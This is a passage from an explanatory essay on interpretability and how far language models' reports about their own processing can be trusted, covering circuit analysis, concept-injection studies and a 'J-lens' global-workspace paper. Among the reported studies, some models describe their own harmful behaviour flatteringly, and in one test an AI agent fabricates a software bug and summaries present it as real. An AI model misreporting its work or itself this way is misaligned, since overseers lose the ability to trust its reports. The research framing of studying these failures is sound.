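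*Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and found that the conclusions changed. The resulting circuits did not behave interchangeably, so they were not just different descriptions of one computation. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims must disclose the assumptions that single out their explanation.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that we don't need a unique explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with two formulations of mechanics that use different basic quantities. If we only want to predict or control a model, several explanations may be equally useful. But if we want to know whether a model found the factor 7 before it said that 91 is not prime, an explanation with that step and one without it can't both be right.

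### When the mapping does the work

The swapping test also depends on which translations between activations and variables researchers allow. Most studies allow only linear ones, which treat a variable as a direction or a small set of directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly.

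Different inputs normally leave different activations, so a powerful enough translation can recognise the input from the activation and work out the algorithm's variable itself. After a swap, it can pick an activation that makes the network give the predicted output. This is roughly how an unrestricted translation gets round a test of cause and effect, which the wall that Searle compared to a word processor fails.

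Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models whose parameters were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". An untrained model can't do this, but when the translation was complex enough, the model passed 100 percent of the swapping tests for an algorithm that solves the task.

Linear translations avoid this result, but they may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, and there is growing evidence that some networks do this. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. But they found that the translation needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. This suggests comparing how well the same kind of translation works on a trained model and on an untrained copy, much as Hewitt and Liang tested their probes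 on random labels. If it works equally well on both, its success is not evidence that the trained model uses the algorithm.

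## How far reports of one's own processing can be trusted

Probing and patching require access to a model's activations, but anyone can ask a model how it reached an answer. The reply can be wrong, as it was when Claude described how it added 36 and 59. This example doesn't show that such replies are always wrong, or that they are equally unreliable on every subject. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how far people's reports of their own thinking can be trusted, and many recent experiments on language models are based on theirs.

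### Explaining a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In one of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of them chosen to make a certain answer more likely in a later task. For example, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. The researchers immediately asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as the reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

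In another study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some people may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

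Some of the students' explanations may have been right. About half of the students who gave an expected answer after learning the pair would have given it without the pair, just as a model may have picked the hinted answer without the hint. For those students, the true explanation may be that their mother used the detergent.

Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this by comparing two numbers for each expected answer. The first was how many students said, when asked directly, that the pairs had influenced them. The second was an estimate of how many had actually been influenced, based on the difference between students with and without the relevant pair. The first number ranged from 0 to 244 percent of the second. For some answers, then, the pairs had an influence that nobody reported, and for others many more students reported an influence than had probably been influenced.

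The researchers also described the experiment to people who hadn't taken part and asked them how likely each pair was to affect each answer. These observers' judgments correlated positively with the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the students, like the observers, had judged what would be a plausible cause.

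People can be right about their reasons without observing their own thinking. A driver who says she stopped because the light turned red is right, but a passenger would have said the same. When observers give the same answer as the person herself, her answer is not evidence that she has special access to her own thinking. She may still have it, though, and the driver may well remember seeing the light change.

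The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. In one of these studies, women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five things, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the women had some access to what had influenced them. They recommended studying when people have access to their mental processes rather than whether they have it.

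This advice is good and compatible with most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence. They deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They also accept that their studies don't rule out accurate reports when researchers coach people in introspection and interrupt them in the middle of a judgment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study have mistaken what introspection is supposed to be about. For instance, a shopper might correctly report that the pair on the right seemed smoothest to her without knowing that its position made it seem so.

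### Remembering and inferring

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that inaccurate reports come from asking people for information they never attended to, which they have to infer instead of remember. When people think aloud, they put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory.

Someone who multiplies 27 by 14 in her head can report that she got 270, then 108, and added them to make 378, because she had to keep those numbers in mind. If we ask how she knew that 4 × 7 is 28, she can only say that it came to her, or guess that she learned it at school.

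Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment that shows how guesses about one's own thinking can go wrong. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds of this hint, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned the hint.

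That third may not have remembered the swinging cord's effect either. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not. They knew they had thought of a pendulum, but apparently not what had made them think of it.

### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

People pay attention to which of two things they are choosing, so we might expect them to notice if they got the other one. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed people the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

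In 354 such trials, people noticed the swap at once only 46 times, or 13 percent. The figure was at most 26 percent even including swaps they said afterwards they had noticed. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Hall et al. (2010) got similar results with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*. People noticed no more than a third of those swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

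The reasons people gave for "choosing" the wrong face were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real choices. Some mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, which can't have been why they picked her. But others described the face they had really chosen, mentioning a smile, for example, when the woman in the photograph in front of them looked solemn, so they had evidently kept part of their original reason.

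The experiment is strong evidence that people can give a fluent and confident reason for a choice they never made. It is weaker evidence about their reasons for choices they did make. Johansson and colleagues mention the radical view that these reasons are usually invented too, since they were so similar to the reasons people gave for choices they hadn't made. But people may have described what they liked about the face in front of them. After a real choice, that may be the feature that attracted them to it.

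A language model that explains its "No" about 91 is in a similar position, because the "No" is already part of its input.

### What a model's report has to show

Suppose a model is given a hostile film review, and a user asks whether the model's internal state represents the review as hostile. The model outputs "yes", and a probe of that state gives the same result. The report is accurate, but the model may have produced it without observing its internal state.

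A model's report about its internal state counts as evidence of that state only if the state caused the report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call this grounding in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. Researchers can test for it by changing the state and checking whether the report changes too.

The report must also depend on privileged access, meaning that an outsider could not have reached the same conclusion from the same input. The report about the film review fails this test because anyone who read the review would say it was hostile.

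Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model must carry out a second-order computation, meaning one that represents something about its own state. A model could answer the user's question correctly just by judging the review again. It would then use its internal states, as it does in every task, without representing anything about them.

This condition is the hardest to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect tampering reliably, and its messages would have the right cause, but it would not be monitoring the model's states as such. This difference matters even to someone who only wants to detect tampering, because the rule would print the same message if an odd prompt made the activations large.

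### Predicting one's own behaviour

In 2024 Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. A model did this more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. This is good evidence of privileged access, but, as Binder and colleagues noted, the first model could have succeeded by running through the task and reading off the result. To predict which letter its answer to a question would start with, for example, a model only has to work out the answer. Doing so would not give it any information about how it reached that answer.

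Other tests don't even establish privileged access. In 2025 Ji-An and colleagues took short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and recorded the model's activation for each. They picked a direction in activation space and gave each description one of two labels, depending on where its activation fell along that direction. The model then saw some labelled descriptions and had to label new ones. It did better than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence of introspection.

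Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same descriptions, using only the tokens' vectors from before the first layer. The classifiers matched or beat the model, so the model could have succeeded just by noticing what the descriptions with each label had in common. They also trained a probe on randomly shuffled labels to get a direction unrelated to the descriptions' meaning. For this direction, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

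They found the same weakness in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In this test, a prompt contradicts a fact the model knows, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France, and the model has to judge how strongly its activations favour the true answer or the false one. Classifiers that saw only the two competing answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", did better than the models.

A classifier's success shows only that the test can't detect whether the model has access to its activations; the model may still have it. The result with shuffled labels is stronger evidence against access, because the model failed when the meaning of the descriptions couldn't help it.

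In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine kinds of test, then had the models predict their own rates of each behaviour. One test counted how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each academic subject. The correlation between predicted and measured rates, which would be 1 for perfect predictions, averaged 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they could see the exact questions.

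The researchers then asked the models the same thing about "capable AI agents in general", again showing them the questions. These answers predicted each model's behaviour slightly better than its answers about itself did, with a correlation of 0.28. The average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still, at 0.35. Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel out. But even without averaging, a model's answers about itself had a correlation with its own behaviour only 0.02 higher than with other models' behaviour.

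Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were among the 12 models, but their self-descriptions were no more accurate about what was specific to them than those of the smaller models. In some tests, little was specific to any one model because the same things were difficult for all of them. In others, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model. The models also described themselves flatteringly, estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

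Nisbett and Wilson found something very similar when they compared students with observers. The models' reports about themselves seem to be based on a theory of how AI assistants behave.

### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers can test whether a model's reports draw on its internal states by putting something into the activations that isn't in the prompt. In 2025 Lindsey told some of Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their network. In some trials he added a vector for a concept to the model's activations, and in every trial he asked whether the model detected a thought and what it was about. The models sometimes detected one and occasionally named the concept. The prompt was the same with and without the injection, so the models couldn't have told the difference from their input.

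Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. In 80 total trials without an injection, neither model claimed to detect anything. With an injection, the results depended on the layer. At the best layer, Qwen reported a thought in 53.9 percent of its coherent responses and Llama in 31.7 percent. They named the right concept much less often, Qwen in at most 13.9 percent and Llama in at most 12.9 percent.

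The wrong guesses were mostly unrelated to the injected concept. About three quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly detect the injected concept, we would expect near misses, such as "butter" for "bread". Some correct guesses may not show introspection either, because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it anyway. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it mentioned the concept much less often.

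Some of the detections are doubtful too. In one of the settings where Qwen did well, it also said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. When the researchers asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3 percent of trials. An injection therefore makes the model more likely to agree with strange suggestions. However, it reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with any of these suggestions, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it can detect that something is unusual, but not what it is.

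Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from other unusual states. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were intervened on" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so the team added trials in which the prompt, not an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, although they were instructed to distinguish the two. The models had privileged access to something, but they apparently detected a general oddity, and they misjudged its source.

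Smaller models may not detect changes to their own activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary test questions, and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of trials with and without an alteration, the models' answers distinguished the two about as well as guessing would (an AUROC of 0.5007, where guessing scores 0.5). Yet a linear probe, which Ferrara used on two of the models, detected the alterations with 75 percent accuracy in one and 95.8 percent in the other.

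Ferrara's result may differ from Lederman and Mahowald's because the models differed in size, but the alterations and questions were different too. Both studies suggest that a model may register a change without reporting it, so a denial is poor evidence that the information is missing. One of Ferrara's models always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but was less confident in it when there had been an alteration. When the large models denied detecting an injected thought, their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, but later layers reversed this.

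### When the question changes the state

A model may also report a state that the question itself has produced. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) recorded 100 conversations with each of eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes on four contrasts, including happy versus sad and bored versus interested. The happy/sad probe detects whether a model is inclined to respond in a happy or a sad way, and a model can be so inclined without feeling anything. After each response, they asked the model to rate how happy or interested it was from 0 to 9, and compared the rating with the probe's reading.

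Asking the model for a rating moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from where it was at the start of the model's next reply when no one asked for a rating. Asking about the length of the last response moved it just as far. Where ratings and readings were clearly related, the reading after the rating question explained 13.6 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with only 2 percent for the reading before it.

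The ratings depend partly on these states. When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32. So if a question has changed both how happy and how interested the model is, its happiness rating might reflect its interest. Martorell and Bianchi found no improvement in larger models, though the largest they tested is small by current standards.

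### Learning to give accurate reports

Training can make reports much more accurate. Ferrara trained one model to report alterations, then tested it on alterations in directions it had not trained on. The model correctly identified all 100 trials with an alteration and all 100 without one. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may add a mechanism for that one task, so accurate reports after training don't show that the model could already observe itself.

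Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models on something more like ordinary reasons for a choice, and Atkinson and colleagues later used the same method. The model makes choices on behalf of invented characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who is buying a washing machine. Each machine has five attributes, and Gregor has a secret weight for each of them. His score for a machine is

*U* = *p*₁*z*₁ + … + *p*₅*z*₅,

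where *p*ᵢ is the weight of an attribute and *z*ᵢ is its value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights are −2 for noise and −1 for price, and the machines are otherwise identical. A quiet, expensive machine with *z* = 0.25 for noise and 0.75 for price scores −0.5 − 0.75 = −1.25. A loud, cheap one with these values reversed scores −1.75. Gregor chooses the quiet one.

In training, the model sees only pairs of machines and the correct choices. Plunkett and colleagues then ask it, in a separate conversation, what weights Gregor would give to noise, price and the rest. The model can't guess the weights from common sense, because they are random, or look back at its choices, because the conversation is new. The researchers found that models reported the weights accurately, but acknowledged that the models might be recalling stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing a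 decision as they made it.

Atkinson and colleagues trained models only on the choices, not on reporting, and tracked how the reports developed. They inferred the weights a model used from its choices and compared these with the weights it reported. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters learned to follow the secret weights long before it could report them. Early in training, the correlation between the secret weights and those it used was already 0.82, but the correlation between the weights it used and those it reported was only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

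Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to make good choices, but their reports did not later improve. Atkinson and colleagues suspected that the information needed for the reports was in the wrong layers. They retrained a 14-billion-parameter model, allowing changes only in the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became markedly better. Information in later layers may arrive too late for the parts of the network that put it into words, just as a model may identify John Lennon too late to look up his wife.

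These results suggested a test that doesn't depend on whether a report sounds right. Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers gradually switched on the small additions that training had made to each network, and estimated how much each part of these additions contributed to the choices and how much to the reports. They then compared the two patterns of contributions using a measure that is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones.

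The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, layer 38 contributed most to both tasks. In the others, layer 38 still contributed most to the reports, but layer 49 contributed most to the choices.

This is the best evidence so far that an accurate report can share a cause with the decision it describes, which a match between the report and the choices could not have shown. The test is still far from practical use, because the two tasks differ considerably at a similarity of 0.34, and the figures are averages over models that were either very accurate or very inaccurate. It also supports only the causal condition, since a model could produce both its choices and its reports from the same stored weights without representing anything about the act of choosing.

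Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour in tests. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the improvement did not carry over well to other kinds. The training also changed the behaviour itself, so the predictions partly described the models as they had been before training.

### What to ask a model about

A model's report is most likely to help when it concerns a stable trait, such as how much weight the model gives to price, because researchers can check it against many of the model's choices. But the report should also predict the model's behaviour better than a general description of AI assistants would, and reports from models without special training often don't.

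A model's report of what it is currently representing can also be useful. For example, Claude correctly gave the number of characters in a line it was about to break. We can check such a report by changing the state and asking again, though the question itself may disturb the state, or the model may detect a change without being able to name it.

Reports are a poor guide to the procedure behind a particular answer. The washing-machine experiments don't contradict this, because Gregor's weights describe what matters to the choice, not how the network compares two machines. Models trained to follow unfamiliar rules have generally failed to explain them. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, learned a game on a four-by-four grid in which a piece can capture only from certain squares. They chose good moves without writing any reasoning, but typically justified them with rules that the game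 doesn't have. After training that let them reason in writing before each move, Llama still stated the wrong rules, and GPT-OSS still said that it didn't know the game.

In another task, the models had to add two numbers from a table, although the instructions never mentioned addition. They often stated this rule correctly, but they had guessed it about as often before any training. Without that comparison, the guesses would have looked like introspection. The models in these experiments were small and their training was narrow, so larger models with broader training may report their processing more accurately.

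Training a model to report its procedures would be hard because someone has to know which reports are correct. Plunkett and colleagues knew the weights because they had chosen them. But to correct a model's account of how it decided that 91 is not prime, trainers would first have to find out by other means how it did so. If they rewarded the accounts that seemed most plausible to them, the model would learn to give plausible accounts whether or not they were correct, as Nisbett and Wilson's students did.

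## Which hidden computations a model is able to report

Claude correctly gave the length of a line it was about to break, but it described the wrong method when asked how it had added 36 and 59. Its reports would be more useful if we knew in advance which hidden steps it can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (July 2026), describes a way to look for steps the model can report in its activations. The paper identifies a small part of Claude's activations that strongly affects both what the model reports and how it reasons silently, and finds that Claude can do much of its routine work without that part.

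### Predictions from a theory of the brain

The researchers took their predictions from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. At Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who had developed the theory further, compared it with the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They explain that, according to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for tasks such as vision and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. A small amount of information also enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. A person can then talk about the information, hold it in mind and use it for whatever she is doing. Information outside the workspace can still guide behaviour, as when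 someone keeps her balance without thinking about it.

Dehaene and Naccache argue that information becomes conscious by entering the workspace. But we can test whether a language model has something that works like a workspace without deciding whether the model is conscious. If it does, the model should be able to report what is in the workspace, bring a concept into it on request, reason with its contents and use the same content for many purposes. The model should not need the workspace for well-practised tasks. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for representations that a model can put into words, then tested whether these representations had the other properties.

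### The Jacobian lens

An activation can make a model more likely to say a word later, even if the word isn't about to appear. To measure this, let *h* be the activation at one layer and position, and let *z* be the vector at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. A small change in *h* causes a roughly proportional change in *z*, and the Jacobian matrix, ∂*z*/∂*h*, is a table of the proportions. For example, if raising the second number in *h* by 0.01 raises the fifth number in *z* by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3.

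The researchers calculated these matrices for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. For each layer, they averaged over all the passages and all the pairs of positions:

*J* = average of ∂*z*/∂*h*.

Multiplying an activation by *J* estimates what it typically contributes to the end of the network. The matrix *U*, which the model normally uses to score the next token, then turns this contribution into words:

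lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*Jh*)).

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This formula, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to output it, on average across contexts.

The averaging matters because an activation's effect in a single prompt depends on both what it represents and what the model is using it for. Suppose that pushing activations along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in each of four contexts. In one of them, a question about legs, the push also raises the score for "eight" by 6, but it has no effect on "eight" in the other three. We would think the direction represented "eight" if we looked only at the question about legs. The average over all four contexts favors "spider", with an effect of 2 compared with 1.5 for "eight".

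An older method, the logit lens, applies *U* directly to the activation, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did with their latent tokens. This assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the last one, which is roughly true near the end of the network but not earlier. Another method, the tuned lens, trains a separate conversion for each layer to predict the model's eventual output, but it tends to skip to the answer. On a prompt where the hidden step was "Mars" and the answer was "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38 percent of the way through the network. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars", but gave meaningless fragments in the earlier layers where the J-lens's output was already readable.

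The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a method that predicts the output well can hide the steps that lead to it.

### From a list of words to the J-space

Each token has its own J-lens vector at each layer, and the token's score depends on how far the activation points along that vector. There are more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so we could build any activation by combining enough of these vectors. The J-space is therefore limited to sums of at most *k* J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, where *k* is usually no more than 25.

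For example, three vectors that point in evenly spaced directions on a plane can be combined to reach every point on it. But if the limit *k* is 1, the J-space is only the three rays along those vectors, and most points on the plane lie outside it. We can split any activation into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space had almost no readable content in the first third of the network. From there until shortly before the output, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once. Together they accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations, so most of what the network represents lies outside the J-space.

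### Replacing an unspoken step

The J-lens also provides a way to intervene. To replace "spider" with "ant" in the question about the animal that spins webs, the researchers write the activation as

*h* = *a* · *v*(spider) + *b* · *v*(ant) + *r*,

where each *v* is a J-lens vector and *r* is everything else. They then exchange *a* and *b* and leave *r* alone. If *a* was 4 and *b* was 0.5, the new activation has 0.5 of "spider" and 4 of "ant". This is the swap that changed Claude's answer from "8" to "6". Such swaps worked as often in Claude Opus 4.5 as in Sonnet 4.5, on 70 percent of two-hop prompts, but on only 54 percent in Claude Haiku 4.5.

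Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping "8" for "6" directly, which suggests that Claude uses "spider" before it has worked out "8". If the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer, so that the animal swap brought in a little "6" along with "ant", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

These swaps don't show that the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. To test this, the researchers built probes for hidden steps without using the J-lens. For a prompt whose hidden step was China, they averaged the activations from other prompts that implied China in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the hidden steps. They split each probe into its J-space part, which explained about 10 to 15 percent of its variation, and the remainder. They then swapped one part at a time on 90 prompts:

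| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held at its normal values | 6% |

The last row is the most informative. Swapping the remainder sometimes changed the answer, but mostly because later layers then wrote the new concept into the J-space. Preventing this almost eliminated the effect. The remainder may represent China less purely, since it could include whatever else the example prompts had in common. Even so, it is striking that such a small part of the probe had as much effect as the J-lens vectors.

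Reports depended even more on the J-space. Claude had to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space part of the concept put the new item among Claude's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest of the concept did so in 5 percent. Swapping the rest had no effect when the J-space part was held fixed.

### One change, many answers

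If the J-space is a workspace, different operations should be able to use the same content. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, making the same change each time. Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". This resembles Davies's test of revision, in which changing one entry for a name changes the meaning of every sentence that contains it.

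The result held better for some kinds of concepts than for others. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space.

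Claude can also bring content into the J-space when asked. When told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, it wrote only the sentence, but the J-lens listed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Claude was less successful at keeping a concept out when asked. Telling it to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often, but when it was told not to think about the concept, the concept appeared almost as often as when it was only mentioned.

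### Using information without reporting it

The experiments so far concern steps that a model leaves out of its text but could probably report. In the experiment with Spanish passages, a swap to "French" changed the author Claude named but not the language it wrote in. The experiment compared four tasks that used the same information. Claude had to name the language, answer a question that required knowing it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all four.

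After the swap, Claude named the language as French. When asked for the word for "hello", it answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola", and it gave the franc as the currency before the euro. But it still detected when the passage contained a French sentence. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

The researchers made these swaps only at the tokens of the question. When Claude continued the passage, attention could still have retrieved the language from the passage's tokens, where the J-space was unchanged. Attention could have done the same when Claude named the language, yet that answer followed the swap. The tasks therefore use the information differently, but the experiment doesn't fully rule out that the J-space plays a role in continuing the passage.

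The line-width experiment avoids this problem because the researchers intervened at every position. They looked for numbers among the top three words in the J-lens readout. They also replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. For one passage, the results were as follows:

| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
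| Continue the passage | None | Line break at about the right column | Unchanged |
| State the character count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The first-letter task is a useful check because Claude never writes a number in it. The count appears in the J-space because the model has to use it. The answer changes from the first letter of "forty" to that of "sixty". Ten other passages showed a similar pattern.

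When Claude continued the passage, the J-space contained no numbers to swap, so the swap had no effect, as expected. More importantly, Claude still broke the line correctly without them. The absence of numbers would be weak evidence if the J-lens couldn't read character counts, but the other two tasks show that it can.

Another experiment changed the J-space without changing the model's underlying representation. The researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, and "python" rose in the J-lens readout. But a probe for the real programming language, from which they had removed the J-space part, barely moved. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved a tense probe by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. Claude can therefore represent that a sentence is in the past tense without having the word "past" ready to report.

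### Unverbalised but not unreportable

In both the spider and line-break examples, Claude used information that it didn't write down, so the two look alike in a transcript. Inside the network, they differ in whether that information was in the J-space, where the model's reports could draw on it. "Spider" was already there, but the character count that Claude used while continuing the passage was not. The count appeared in the J-space only when the task called for it.

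Claude could still report the count, since it stated it correctly when asked. If the J-lens doesn't list something, that shows at most that the model isn't ready to report it at that moment. Some steps are plausibly ones the model could never report. Gurnee and colleagues broke activations down into simpler features and found one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. The J-lens words for such features were unrelated to what the features seemed to represent. But this doesn't prove that the model can never report them, since the J-lens wouldn't have revealed the character count either if the researchers had looked only while Claude was continuing the passage.

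The swap also shows that a report can be correct without drawing on the state that produced the behaviour. It changed the reported count to 65 without moving the line break, so the report and the break depend on different states. The two states normally agree because Claude gets both from the same passage. Similarly, a driver might slow down for a bend by feel, then accurately report her speed by reading the dashboard, which played no part in her braking.

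This may help explain the false account of 36 + 59. Dehaene and colleagues compare it with choice blindness, in which people give reasons for a choice they never made. They suggest that the J-space has the same kind of limited access to how the model works, but say the evidence for this isn't yet sufficient. If the network does the addition outside the J-space, the model might be able to report only the school method it learned from its training text when asked how it added.

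Even when a step is in the J-space, the model may be able to report only its result. If the J-lens listed "seven" while a model was deciding whether 91 is prime, the word alone would not show how the model arrived at 7.

### Taking the J-space away

If the J-space supports flexible reasoning in general, removing it should impair that reasoning more than other abilities. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was about to output, so that the removal wouldn't simply stop it from saying its answer.

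Even when the removal covered the widest range of layers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero, and it became worse than an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at writing sonnets, summarising, translating and answering trivia questions. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning, possibly because writing a step down removes the need to keep it in the J-space.

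Anthropic describes the surviving abilities as automatic. This fits some of the results well, but it is hard to see why classifying sentiment should be automatic and translation should not. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that we could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, but then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a given task will need it.

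A smaller experiment found that reporting a concept and using that same concept for control, such as to avoid naming it, are not quite the same ability. Claude read descriptions that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implies France. Removing the vector for "France" from the early part of the J-space's range hardly affected Claude's ability to name the country. But when the task was to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe, the removal made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake.

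### Changing what a model would say

According to the workspace account, a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say. The account therefore also predicts that changing what the model would say if asked will change what it does even when nobody asks.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted tasks partway through, asked the model to reflect, and trained it to reply with reflections based on ethical principles, but did not train it on the tasks themselves. They then gave it transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had made one up, and asked for a progress summary without asking it to reflect. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), the average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it.

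After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-space before the model replied. When the researchers removed the vectors for 176 such words, the score rose back to 0.22, while the same removal had no effect on the original model. This is good evidence that the training worked by changing what was in the J-space. In a second test, in which the model was instructed to deceive users, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement, so either the training had also changed something else or the researchers' word list was incomplete.

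### What the J-lens can miss

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Photosynthesis" takes several, so the J-lens could show only the fragment "phot". The researchers built a partial remedy, the template lens, by averaging the model's activations just before a particular word across many passages. When they used these vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven as the model answered a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the nationality it gave changed from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not produce this change. A concept can therefore be available for reasoning even when the J-lens has no vector for it.

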